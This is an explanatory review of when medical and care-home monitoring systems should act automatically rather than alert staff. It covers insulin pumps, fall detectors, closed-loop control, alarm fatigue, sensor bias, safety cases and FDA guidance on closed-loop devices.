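# Automatic action and advisory alerts in the monitoring of patients and care-home residents

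## How monitoring systems turn sensor readings into alerts or actions

Hospitals and care homes use sensors to monitor people when no staff are at the bedside. A sensor on the skin measures a patient's glucose, a pad under a mattress registers that a resident has got up, and a device on the wrist detects the jolt of a fall. A monitoring system can use these readings to give an advisory alert, which informs a person who then decides whether and how to act. It can also make an automatic response, such as changing a drug dose, giving the heart a shock, locking a door or calling an ambulance, without waiting for anyone's approval. Designers of safety-critical systems have long considered automatic responses riskier, because nobody can catch a wrong reading before the system acts on it. That view is plausible, but people who receive too many alerts stop answering them, and some automatic devices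 do better than the people whose work they take over.

### From reading to action

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of any such system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate the four to different degrees. A useful description of an "automated" monitor therefore has to specify which functions the machine performs and where a person takes over.

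For example, a hospital patient with diabetes may wear a continuous glucose monitor. According to *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026), the sensor takes a reading every one to five minutes, whereas staff on an ordinary ward usually do a finger-prick test three to five times a day. Software then analyses the reading, in the simplest case by comparing it with two limits. For most inpatients, the statement recommends a low alarm at 4.4 mmol/l, slightly above the 3.9 at which hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) begins, and a high alarm at 13.9. The next step is to choose whether to give sugar, give insulin, withhold insulin, or first do a finger-prick test in case the sensor is wrong. A person or a machine then carries out that choice.

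An advisory system analyses the readings and sounds an alarm at the bedside or the nursing station, and a nurse decides what to do and does it. The nurse may know things that the reading doesn't show. For example, the patient may be lying on the sensor, and pressure on it can produce a falsely low value. Or the last insulin injection may have been two hours ago, in which case Olsen and colleagues advise against another correction dose of rapid-acting insulin, because overlapping doses can push glucose too low later.

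An automated insulin pump performs all four functions. *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults*, a 2024 review, describes its three parts: a glucose sensor, a pump, and an algorithm that calculates how much insulin the pump delivers. Most of these pumps are "hybrid" systems whose users still have to enter their meals, because insulin delivered under the skin acts too slowly for the pump to control the rise in glucose after a meal on its own. At least one system, CamAPS HX, does not require this.

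The same division applies in a care home. When a bed sensor detects that the weight of a resident with dementia has left the mattress, software infers that the resident is up. If the system pages a carer, the carer may find the resident in the bathroom or sitting on the edge of the bed, and decides what to do. If the system is connected to the lock on the outside door, it can operate the lock without a carer's decision. A fall sensor can likewise page a carer or call an ambulance automatically.

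Some advisory systems also choose an action but leave a person to carry it out. Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues (2026) tested such software in *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*, a pilot study in which an algorithm guided insulin dosing for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

### Between informing and acting

Automation can range from sounding an alarm to acting without telling the user. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), a human-factors design standard for aviation, lists ten levels. At the lowest level, the system offers no assistance. At the next three, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At the fifth, it acts if the user approves, and at the sixth, it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top four, it acts without consulting the user, and the levels differ only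 in whether it tells the user afterwards. Five levels are enough for monitoring. The table applies them to the two examples, and its entries are illustrations, not descriptions of particular products.

| Step | Glucose sensor in a hospital | Bed or fall sensor in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | An alarm sounds when glucose falls below the limit | A pager shows that a resident has left the bed |
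| Recommendation | Software proposes a dose, which a nurse gives or does not give | The page includes advice to check the outside door |
| Action after approval | The pump changes its rate once a nurse confirms | The door locks once a carer presses a button |
| Action unless vetoed | The pump changes its rate after a short delay unless a nurse cancels | An ambulance call goes out after a countdown unless someone cancels |
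| Action without notice | The pump changes its rate and staff can look it up later | The door locks as soon as the resident gets up |

Approval and veto are close together on this scale, but they lead to different results when the person doesn't respond, for example because a nurse is with another patient or a carer has left the pager on a desk. A system that needs approval will not act, whereas one that is only subject to a veto will.

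Fall detection on the Apple Watch is a consumer example of a veto window, the delay in which a person can cancel an automatic action. According to Apple, when the watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows an alert. If the wearer is moving, it calls the emergency services only if the wearer chooses to. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with an alert that grows louder so that people nearby can hear it. Unless someone taps "Cancel", the watch then calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message that gives the location. Apple warns that the watch cannot detect all falls and may mistake other high-impact activity for a fall.

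The veto rule, under which the device calls for help unless the wearer cancels, makes sense here because an unconscious person cannot approve a call. It works less well for residents with dementia. A resident who does not understand why the wrist device is buzzing will not cancel the call, so the failure to cancel is not evidence of a fall.

### In the loop and on the loop

The steps also differ in the person's role. At the information, recommendation and approval steps, a person must decide before the action happens and is therefore *in the loop*. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person supervises and can intervene.

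Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, describe a traditional and an automated way to control devices that treat pain, epilepsy or Parkinson's disease by stimulating nerves. In the traditional arrangement, a clinician programs the stimulation, follows the patient's symptoms and changes the settings at clinic visits. In the automated arrangement, the clinician sets a target value for a body signal, limits on the stimulation and rules for changing it. The device measures the signal, subtracts it from the target and adjusts the stimulation according to the difference. This is a closed loop because each adjustment changes the patient's state, which the sensor then measures to determine the next adjustment. When the loop controls a body variable such as blood glucose, engineers call it physiologic closed-loop control.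 One common method, described in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues, 2019), computes the dose from the current gap between reading and target, the accumulated past gaps, and the speed at which the gap is changing.

Closed-loop devices also need a way to handle bad data. In the designs that Marks and colleagues describe, an unexpected signal value switches the device to a fallback mode, which replaces automatic control with something simpler, such as delivering a fixed dose. The designs include an emergency stop as well.

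Khodaei and colleagues see little difference in principle between manual and automated therapy, because the clinician still sets the goals and judges the results but no longer operates the pump by hand. Marks and colleagues add that automation leaves the clinical team's responsibility unchanged, though the team may have to step in less often. But that reduced contact matters a great deal for safety. An anaesthetist standing next to a running pump and a night carer two corridors away from a door lock they could override are both on the loop, but their chances of catching an error in time are very different.

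Specialists have not settled whether automated insulin pumps should run in automatic or manual mode when patients are in hospital. In 2024 the British guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* recommended switching the pumps to manual mode in patients who are unwell, because their insulin needs can change quickly from day to day. It also noted that staff outside diabetes care would not know the systems. In 2026 Olsen and colleagues recommended leaving automatic mode on for patients who are not critically ill, as long as the patient can manage the pump safely. The Joint British Diabetes Societies for Inpatient Care, one of the two groups behind the 2024 guideline, endorsed the newer statement.

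### Which actions are consequential

An action is consequential if taking it wrongly can harm the person being monitored. If a bed sensor misfires and a lamp comes on in a resident's room, the resident may lose some sleep, but a carer can fix the error by turning the lamp off. Few people would want a nurse to approve turning on the lamp. But if a glucose sensor reads too high, which some drugs can cause, and the pump delivers extra insulin, nobody can remove the insulin, and it keeps lowering the patient's glucose after the error is discovered.

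Whether an automatic action is consequential depends both on whether it can be reversed and on what harm it can do in the meantime. A carer can quickly unlock a door, but a resident can come to harm while it is locked, either by being trapped in a fire or by panicking in front of it. An unneeded ambulance call mostly wastes other people's time, and if a watch made the call, its wearer can stay on the line and explain. The call becomes consequential if the crew takes a frail and confused resident to hospital anyway. Withholding treatment can also be consequential. For example, a pump that cuts the insulin because the patient is lying on the sensor leaves the patient with too little.

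### When the alert is wrong, or nobody heeds it

A false alarm is an alert given when the event it reports has not happened. A non-actionable alarm needs no response, whether it is true or false. For example, a bed alarm may correctly report that a resident has got up, but only for the usual trip to the bathroom. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites earlier studies that put non-actionable alarms at more than 80% of the total. The positive predictive value of an alert is the share of alerts that are true. If a bed sensor pages a carer 90 times in a month and the resident is out of bed nine of those times, the positive predictive value is 10%.

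Alarm fatigue occurs when people exposed to too many alarms, most of them false or requiring no action, respond more slowly or not at all. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition, so they proposed a working one that also includes sensory overload and emotional strain. They describe a "crying wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms reduce staff's trust in the system until they ignore even an alarm that signals a real emergency.

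Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. The FAA standard distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People miss a problem because the automation gave no warning, or they follow a wrong recommendation, sometimes despite contrary evidence in front of them. According to the standard, early training may make new users less likely to accept wrong recommendations, but it is less likely to prevent missed problems or experts' errors.

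### The claim and the reasons to doubt it

The claim to test is that, for consequential actions, a system that acts on a sensor reading by itself puts the monitored person at greater risk than one that alerts someone who then decides. The FAA standard has a similar general rule that automation should at most suggest a preferred action when uncertainty and risk are greater. The rule has some force in medicine because, as Khodaei and colleagues warn, a badly performing controller can do irreversible or fatal harm.

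Machines act faster and more steadily than people do. In tests reported by MIT News in 2022, an algorithm for dosing anaesthetic mostly matched the anaesthetists' choices while the patient was unconscious. But it adjusted the dose as often as every five seconds, while the anaesthetists, who had other work to do, typically did so every 20 to 30 minutes. The algorithm was not built for the start of anaesthesia and could not detect the end of surgery, so its advantage applies only to the long period in between.

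Trials of insulin treatment also suggest that much of the value of a sensor reading depends on how reliably it leads to action. In three randomised trials that Olsen and colleagues cite, automated pumps raised the share of time that hospital patients spent in the target glucose range by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with injections or the patients' usual treatment. Continuous sensors without automatic dosing raised it by about 7 points compared with finger-prick tests in a pooled analysis of six trials, and by about 15 points in a trial that added a dosing protocol and a specialist team. The trials used different target ranges and different patients, so these gains cannot be compared directly.

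The other reason is that an alert is safer than an automatic response only if someone reads it, considers it alongside what else is known about the patient, and acts in time. A nurse with alarm fatigue may not come, and one with automation bias may approve any proposed dose. If nurses approve every proposal, the system gives the same doses as an automatic one, but later.

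## Why the same sensor error can cost more when the system acts by itself

A wrong reading sends a carer on a wasted trip if the monitoring system only gives alerts, but a system that acts by itself can respond to the same reading by giving a patient a drug they don't need. The theoretical case against automatic action starts from this difference, and simple arithmetic shows how large it is and when it disappears.

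### Why most alerts about rare events are false

In a hypothetical care home, 50 residents have 100 falls a year between them. A detection system checks each resident once an hour and gives an alert if its software infers a fall, so it makes 438,000 decisions a year. Its assumed sensitivity of 95% means that it detects 95 of the 100 falls. Its assumed specificity of 99.9% means that it correctly gives no alert in 99.9% of the hours without a fall.

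Even at a specificity of 99.9%, most of the detector's alerts are false. There are about 437,900 monitored hours without a fall each year, and one false alert per thousand of those hours adds up to about 438 false alerts. Only 95 of the 533 alerts, or 18%, are true. If the specificity is 99% instead, the home gets about 4,379 false alerts a year, and only 2% of all alerts are true. Carers then answer 12 alerts a day and find a resident who has fallen about once every four days.

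Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the less specific system is still right in 99% of its decisions, and a system that never gave an alert would be right in 99.98%. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes the same effect in software that looks for rare laboratory mistakes, such as a blood sample labelled with the wrong patient's name. It recommends evaluating such software by its positive predictive value and by the number of alerts it gives per specimen tested. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the system is sensitive and has a low false alarm rate.

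Positive predictive value falls fastest when the false alert rate first rises above zero. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* gives the example of a breathalyser whose positive predictive value is 100% if it never wrongly accuses a sober driver, but 50% if it accuses 10% of them. In the care home, a false alert rate of just 0.1% lowers positive predictive value to 18%. If the system checked residents every minute with the same 99.9% specificity, it would produce about 26,000 false alerts a year, so a specificity figure means little unless the manufacturer also gives the number of decisions.

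Requiring stronger evidence of a fall can reduce false alerts, but the system will then usually miss more real falls. *Tapping Into the Wells of Social Energy* (2015), a simulation study of fall identification, treats a false alarm as a waste of help and a missed fall as possibly the worst kind of failure, because a person's recovery depends heavily on how soon they get medical attention. This reasoning leads designers to set a low threshold for evidence. In an advisory system, the resulting false alarms lead to unnecessary trips. An automatic system with the same threshold takes a wrong action on each false alarm, so a threshold that suits an alert may be far too low for an action.

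### Comparing the two designs

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed that either a person or a machine should detect failures, whichever has the higher expected value. The calculation uses each one's chance of missing a failure or giving a false alarm, the consequences of right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are. A similar calculation can compare automatic and advisory monitoring. It needs seven quantities, and the values below are again assumptions.

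| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of alerts that are true | 0.18 |
| B | Benefit of acting at once on a true alert | 10 |
| H | Harm of acting on a false alert | 5, 1 or 0.1 |
| s | Chance that the person acts on a true alert | 0.9 |
| f | Chance that the person acts on a false alert | 0.05 |
| d | Share of the benefit left after the person's delay | 0.9 |
| k | Cost of the person's attention, per alert | 0.05 |

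An automatic system acts on every alert, so the average alert is worth

pB − (1 − p)H.

With an advisory system, the person acts on only some of the true alerts, and does so late. They also act on a few of the false ones, and each alert takes up some of their attention. The average alert is then worth

psdB − (1 − p)fH − k.

The advisory system is better if the second amount is larger than the first, which simplifies to

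(1 − p)(1 − f)H > p(1 − sd)B + k.

The left side is the harm that the person prevents by not acting on false alerts. The right side is the loss from involving the person, which consists of missed true alerts, delayed help and the attention the person spends on alerts.

With the values in the table, the right side is 0.18 × (1 − 0.81) × 10 + 0.05, or about 0.39, and the left side is about 0.78 times H. If H is 5, which might stand for an unnecessary hospital trip for a frail and confused resident, the left side is 3.9 and the advisory system is much better. It is still better if H is 1, when the left side is 0.78. If H is 0.1, which might stand for a lamp that comes on in the night, the left side is only 0.08 and automatic action is better. The two designs break even when H is about 0.5, a twentieth of the benefit of a correct action. Below that, the system should act by itself even though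 82% of the alerts are false.

If alarm fatigue cuts s to 0.3, carers respond to only 30% of true alerts. The right side then rises to about 1.36 and the break-even harm to about 1.75, so automatic action becomes the better choice when H is 1. Tired carers may also respond to fewer false alerts, but this hardly helps the case for advisory alerts because f is already 0.05. Even if f fell to zero, the left side would rise only from 0.78 to 0.82.

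| Harm of a wrong action (H) | Automatic | Advisory, attentive staff (s = 0.9) | Advisory, fatigued staff (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The table gives the average value of an alert under each design. When H is 5, automatic action is worse than having no system, and fatigued staff still do much better than the machine.

People who trust the system too much weaken the advisory design about as much as people who ignore it. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants followed a computer's recommended manoeuvre 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. If carers behaved the same way, the break-even harm would be about 1.8, almost the same as with fatigue. The participants had a different task, so this is only weak evidence that an f of 0.05 may be optimistic.

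The inequality ranks the two designs but does not show whether either is worth having. If only 2% of alerts are true, H is 1 and the staff are fatigued, the average advisory alert has a slightly negative value, and the home would do better to switch the system off. The inequality also assumes that both designs use the same threshold, but a designer could have a system alert a carer on weak evidence and act only on strong evidence. Somebody also has to choose the values, and a manager worried about lawsuits and a resident who wants to walk about at night may disagree about how much harm a locked door does.

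### Sensor errors in a closed loop

The calculation treats each alert as a separate event. In a closed loop, one sensor error can affect dose after dose.

Feedback corrects many errors. If an insulin pump delivers 20% less than it should, the patient's glucose stays high, the sensor measures this, and the controller increases the dose until glucose comes down. Much the same happens if the patient has become less sensitive to insulin. But feedback cannot correct a steady error in the sensor, because the controller has no other measure of the patient's glucose. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook chapter on control, says that feedback makes a system robust to uncertainty but can also carry sensor noise into the system and make it unstable.

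Suppose a controller is set to keep a patient's glucose at 110 mg/dl (6.1 mmol/l) and the sensor reads 50 mg/dl too high. When the true glucose is 110, the sensor reads 160, so the controller gives more insulin until the reading falls to 110. The true value is then 60 mg/dl (3.3 mmol/l), which is hypoglycaemia, but the display shows the patient on target and an alarm that depends on the same sensor does not sound.

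The result follows from integral action, in which a controller uses the accumulated sum of past gaps between the reading and the target. As long as any gap remains, the sum keeps changing and so does the dose, so the system can settle only when the gap is zero. The lecture notes *Integral action* prove that in a stable loop the controlled value converges to its target. But if the sensor is biased, the reading converges to the target and the true value does not. Here the reading equals the true value plus 50, so when the reading settles at the target of 110, the true value is 60.

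A weaker controller passes on less of the error. If the dose depends only on the current gap between the reading and the target, and each 1 mg/dl of gap produces enough insulin to lower glucose by 3 mg/dl, then three quarters of the sensor error reaches the patient, or 37.5 of the 50 mg/dl. In general the share is K/(1 + K), where K is the strength of the response (here 3). The more tightly a controller holds the reading to its target, the more of the sensor's error reaches the patient. More elaborate control doesn't solve this problem. *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias* (Chandrasekar and Bernstein, 2007) shows that a standard feedback loop with one input and one output cannot bring the true value to its target when both the sensor and the device that delivers the treatment have constant errors.

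An error of 50 mg/dl is large. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, judged average sensor errors of around 12% acceptable for automatic control. If the target is 110 mg/dl, a sensor that reads 12% too high would bring the patient to about 98, which is harmless. They were more worried about rare large errors, especially because sensors are less accurate when glucose is low. They noted that some systems compared the sensor with a finger-prick test only every 12 or even 48 hours, so an inaccurate sensor could cause wrong insulin doses for a long time before anyone noticed.

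Backup rules help only if the sensor error doesn't affect them too. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the protocol of a diabetes trial, required participants to check the sensor before breakfast and the evening meal. They had to recalibrate it if it read more than 3.0 mmol/l (54 mg/dl) above the finger-prick value, so an error of 50 mg/dl would not have triggered recalibration. The system also stopped insulin when the sensor reading fell to 4.3 mmol/l, but with that error the true value would already be about 1.5 mmol/l, which can cause seizures or coma. Another rule, which stopped insulin when glucose fell rapidly, would still have worked, because a constant error doesn't change the measured speed of the fall.

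A person who relies on the same bad readings makes the same mistake. Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton (2017), in *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy*, simulated 30 days of insulin pump treatment guided by blood glucose meters, using the published characteristics of 43 commercial models. Meters that tended to read higher led to lower long-term glucose in the simulated patients, and the bias also changed how many severe hypoglycaemic events they had. A nurse who repeatedly corrects a patient's glucose towards a target using a biased meter is in effect a slow closed loop. But the nurse may see the patient sweating and confused, distrust the reading and test again, which can save the patient.

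A controller with a looser target also limits the damage from a sensor error. Blauw and colleagues describe "control-to-range" systems, which change the insulin only when the reading approaches a low or a high limit. If the limits were 70 and 180 mg/dl, a patient at 110 with a sensor reading of 160 would get no extra insulin. The drawback is that ordinary control would be somewhat less precise.

### Delay, missing information and shared faults

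Delay can make a controller overshoot even with a perfect sensor. According to Blauw and colleagues, rapid-acting insulin under the skin has its strongest effect after about 90 minutes and can keep working for up to eight hours, while the controller should normally set a new dose about every 15 minutes. Suppose a crude controller ignores earlier doses. The patient's glucose is 200, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 but does nothing for the first hour. The controller gives the three units needed, then three more after 15, 30 and 45 minutes because the reading hasn't changed. The patient has now received 12 units, four times the right amount. The controller stops the insulin when glucose plunges, but this is too late to prevent the overshoot. If the patient recovers with the help of sugar, the cycle can start again.

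Real controllers reduce this risk by keeping track of how much insulin is still active, which a computer can do more reliably than a busy nurse. But insulin cannot raise glucose, so after an overshoot the controller can only stop and wait. Some systems add a second pump with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The problem is smaller for nerve stimulators because a change in stimulation immediately changes the energy delivered to the body, as Marks and colleagues point out. But the signal these devices measure may respond more or less strongly to stimulation than the designer assumed, and the device will then adjust by the wrong amount.

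An accurate sensor can also miss important information. Khodaei and colleagues list research systems that adjust drugs such as phenylephrine, which narrows blood vessels, according to a patient's average blood pressure. If the patient is bleeding internally, the pressure falls, the system gives more of the drug, and the pressure returns to target, which hides the continued bleeding. An attentive nurse might notice that the dose keeps rising or that the patient has turned pale. Designers can add measurements, and the fluid-replacement controllers in the same list also use heart rate and three other signals. But extra sensors don't always supply the information in time. A motion sensor can detect that someone with diabetes has started to exercise, but Blauw and colleagues note that insulin should fall well before then.

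Automation also changes how errors are distributed across patients. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a different nurse, and each nurse has a 1% chance of making a serious dosing error on a given day. There will be about ten errors a day, usually between four and 16. Now suppose all 1,000 patients have pumps with the same software, which has a 1% chance each day of a fault that affects every pump. The average is again ten errors a day, but on most days there are none and on a few days there are 1,000. This difference matters to a hospital because its staff can rescue ten patients but not 1,000 at once.

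Shared software also has an advantage because one correction can reach everybody. Marks and colleagues describe a brain implant for epilepsy whose developers can use data from many patients to improve the control rules and then send the new rules to the implants. Whether this makes patients safer depends on how well the developers test the rules first.

### What a person needs to be a useful check

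Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an automated system can reliably reduce risk only if they can change the outcome, know enough about the situation, can stay attentive and follow through on a decision, and want to prevent the harm. To meet these conditions, nurses and carers who mean well need independent information, enough time, real authority and few enough alerts.

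Independent information matters most, and the cost calculation shows why. If a carer knows only that the alert went off, they cannot distinguish true alerts from false ones, so s and f are equal. Call both of them q. The average advisory alert is then worth

q(pdB − (1 − p)H) − k.

A carer who has only the alert to go on can't improve on the better of two simpler options, acting automatically on every alert or having no system. If acting on the alerts does more good than harm on average, the carer only adds delay and missed cases. If it does more harm than good, the carer should ignore all the alerts. A human check is worthwhile only if the person can find out something the system didn't use, for instance by doing a finger-prick test or looking into the room.

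The person also has to notice the error before it causes harm. A nurse may have several minutes to check a slowly falling glucose level, but a carer who gets an alert when an unsteady resident stands up may have seconds. Designers can allow more time by giving alerts earlier. Jones describes the drawback in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on collision warnings for drivers. Earlier warnings leave more time to respond, but more of them are unnecessary, which reduces drivers' trust. The same conflict exists in a care home, where an alert at the first movement in bed gives the carer more time but also goes off whenever the resident turns over.

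Authority means the person can really stop or change the action. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that routinely disregards what the person does. A night carer who can see that a door has locked by mistake but must phone a manager before opening it has very little authority. Lack of choice may also affect how people understand their task. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than the others and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

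Too many alerts leave too little time to check each one properly. If each check takes ten minutes, the care home with 99.9% specificity spends about 15 minutes a day on alerts, and the one with 99% specificity spends two hours. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) attributes the many false alarms behind the "crying wolf" effect to low alarm thresholds. A threshold set low to avoid missing anything may therefore cause people to miss more real events.

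Cutting alerts as far as possible doesn't solve the problem either. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them, and considered what happens when the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. A nurse supervising a reliable pump similarly has little to do until something goes badly wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making oversight a motivating job in which people see their contribution as meaningful. This may help, but even a motivated nurse can't watch 20 pumps at once.

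### When automatic action is the better choice

Automatic action has a clear advantage when seconds matter. A heart in ventricular fibrillation pumps almost no blood, and a device that waited for someone to approve a shock would often wait too long. Marks and colleagues give less dramatic examples. The epilepsy implant stimulates the brain when it detects signs of a seizure. In Parkinson's disease, some bursts of abnormal brain activity last only seconds, too short for a patient or clinician to adjust the stimulation by hand. Patients also can't easily adjust it while asleep.

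Suppose that 90% of an implant's detections are true and that only a tenth of the benefit would remain by the time a person responded. With the other values unchanged, a wrong action would have to do almost nine times as much harm as a right one does good for the advisory design to be better. This result depends on both the detector's accuracy and the urgency. With the care home's detector, where 18% of alerts are true, the same delay raises the break-even harm only to about 2.2, less than a quarter of the benefit.

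Acting automatically can also be right when nobody is there to respond. For an unconscious person who lives alone, s is zero, and an alert that only sounds in the room achieves nothing. The system should then act, but only if acting does more good than harm on average. With the care home's figures, this requires H to be below about 2.2. A phone call for help would probably meet that limit, but an action with a harm of 5 would not.

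The remaining case is an action whose errors cause little harm or are easy to reverse, and one device can need different rules for different actions. Blauw and colleagues describe pumps that reduce or stop insulin when glucose gets low and leave all other dosing to the patient. Pressure on the sensor can cause falsely low readings, which typically last 15 to 30 minutes. Pausing insulin for that long usually does little harm, whereas an unneeded dose keeps acting for hours. A hospital could therefore reasonably let a pump pause insulin by itself for a limited time but require a nurse's approval before it gives an extra dose.

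## What hazard analysis and regulators ask of systems that act

Before many patients have used a device, engineers and regulators usually have to decide whether it may act by itself. They rely on hazard analysis, which means listing the ways the device could harm someone, judging how likely and how serious each one is, and adding safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The results count as evidence because the people who make the lists know pumps, sensors and hospital wards well. But a list of hazards doesn't show how often each one occurs, and it leaves out any failure that nobody thought of.

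### A safety case for a person in the loop

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It includes the hazards that could make that claim false, a safeguard against each hazard, and evidence that the safeguards work. Engineers mostly write safety cases for machines, but a person who approves a machine's decisions is also a safeguard, so the safety case needs evidence that the person's approval works as one.

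Suppose a hospital wants software to propose insulin doses from a glucose sensor, with a nurse approving each one. The claim might be that at most one proposal in 10,000 leads to a serious overdose. A short version of the rest could look like this:

| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads too high and the software proposes too much insulin | The nurse does a finger-prick test before approving a large dose | Records of how often nurses do the test and how often it changes the dose |
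| The nurse approves without checking | The screen hides the proposal until the nurse enters the test result | Trials with deliberately wrong proposals during ordinary shifts |
| The nurse is busy and nobody answers | The proposal expires and a second nurse gets an alert | Response times, including nights and weekends |
| The nurse notices an error after approving the dose | A stop button on the pump works without a password | Timed tests with ward staff |

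If one proposal in 500 is dangerously high, nurses must stop 95% of the dangerous ones for the claim to hold. Participants in the manoeuvre experiment described earlier followed wrong advice 56.6% of the time. Nurses who did the same would let through about one overdose per 880 proposals, 11 times the limit of one per 10,000. A hospital that relies on nurses to approve every dose therefore still has to show that this safeguard works.

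The hospital could write a safety case for automatic dosing in the same form, with a dose limit and a fault detector in place of the nurse, and compare the two cases. The usual weakness of safety cases is that the organisation writing one wants to use or sell the system, so someone with no stake in the outcome should look for flaws in the argument.

### The hazards of closed-loop devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises manufacturers of closed-loop devices in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The advice covers insulin pumps, ventilators that adjust a patient's oxygen, machines that adjust anaesthetic gas, and similar equipment. It is not binding, and manufacturers can satisfy the law in other ways.

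The FDA expects closed-loop devices to deliver treatment more consistently, reduce under- and overdosing, and act where manual adjustment would be too slow. They can also relieve caregivers of simple readjustments, leaving more time for the rest of a patient's care. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, adds that automated ventilation could let caregivers manage more patients during a pandemic and that automation may prevent errors caused by fatigue. But the FDA is also concerned that reducing clinicians' involvement creates new hazards, which it groups by whether they come from the patient, the device or the user.

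Patients respond differently to the same dose, and illness, a meal or another drug can change one patient's response. The FDA recommends that manufacturers measure this variation and test the worst realistic cases. It also wants them to identify where the device uses less information than clinicians do now, for example a single measurement instead of a full assessment of the patient. Two devices treating the same patient can also interfere with each other. If one gives an anaesthetic, which can lower blood pressure, and another gives a drug that raises it, each disturbs the variable that the other controls.

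A machine can also change a treatment by applying a well-tested rule more often. In the FDA's example, study staff adjust an infusion once an hour using a fixed table, while the controller applies the same table more frequently. If the drug acts slowly, the controller may give repeated doses before the first one takes effect, like the crude insulin controller described earlier. A successful trial of nurses following a rule is therefore weak evidence that a machine can follow it safely.

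Device hazards include movement that disturbs the reading, lost connections, cyberattacks, and pumps that deliver a different amount from the one the controller set. The FDA also warns that a sensor accurate enough for use on its own may not be accurate enough inside a closed loop. One reason is that a controller uses the size of every reading to set the dose, while an alarm only needs to be accurate near its limit. A controller may also act on a two-second jump caused by the patient moving, which a nurse glancing at the screen would usually ignore. If a reading arrives a minute late, a controller that adjusts a fast-acting drug every few seconds could overshoot, though the same delay makes little difference to a nurse who visits every hour.

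The sensor may also measure something slightly different from what the device is meant to control. Automatic oxygen devices for newborns are meant to control the oxygen in arterial blood, but measuring that continuously may be impossible, so they rely on a pulse oximeter. The oximeter estimates oxygen through the skin and can be less accurate when oxygen is low, which is when the baby most needs a correct response. The FDA recommends that manufacturers establish how closely the two measurements agree in the patients who will use the device, and decide what the controller does when the signal is poor or missing.

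Use hazards arise because a clinician who used to adjust the treatment now mostly watches. The FDA warns that clinicians may become complacent, lose track of the patient's condition, and eventually lose the skill to take over. A controller can make this worse by keeping a measurement normal while the patient deteriorates, as in the earlier example of internal bleeding, so the usual alarm never sounds. The FDA's remedy is to show staff the current and past doses and to warn them if the device stays at its maximum for longer than expected. The warning is an advisory alert about the automatic response, and it gives a nurse information that the blood pressure reading alone would not show.

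According to the FDA, manufacturers can't always predict these errors until people use the device in realistic conditions, so it recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults. Hazard analysis is thus weakest at predicting human behaviour, which matters most when comparing an automatic response with an alert.

### Dose limits and fallback modes

A dose limit can protect a patient even if nobody notices that a reading is wrong. The FDA suggests limits on the dose at any moment, on how fast it changes, and on the total over time, including any drug the body has not yet responded to. Some limits are absolute. For instance, a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the level in ordinary air.

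The patient in the earlier example has a glucose of 110 mg/dl, which falls by 30 for each extra unit of insulin. If a faulty sensor led the pump to give four extra units, the calculated fall would be 120, more than the starting level, and the patient would be in a coma or dead. A limit of two extra units over the insulin's working time would still let glucose fall to 50, which is dangerous. A limit of one unit would let it fall only to 80, but a patient whose glucose really is 300 would then have to wait for a nurse to give most of the insulin. A dose limit therefore reduces both the harm H of a wrong action and the benefit B of a right one.

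Fallback modes deal with faults that the device can detect. If a sensor comes loose, a drug pump may switch to a preset rate, hold its last rate, or stop. None of these is safe for every drug. A patient who depends on an infusion to maintain blood pressure may collapse within minutes if the pump stops, but a pump that holds a high insulin rate after its sensor fails may cause hypoglycaemia.

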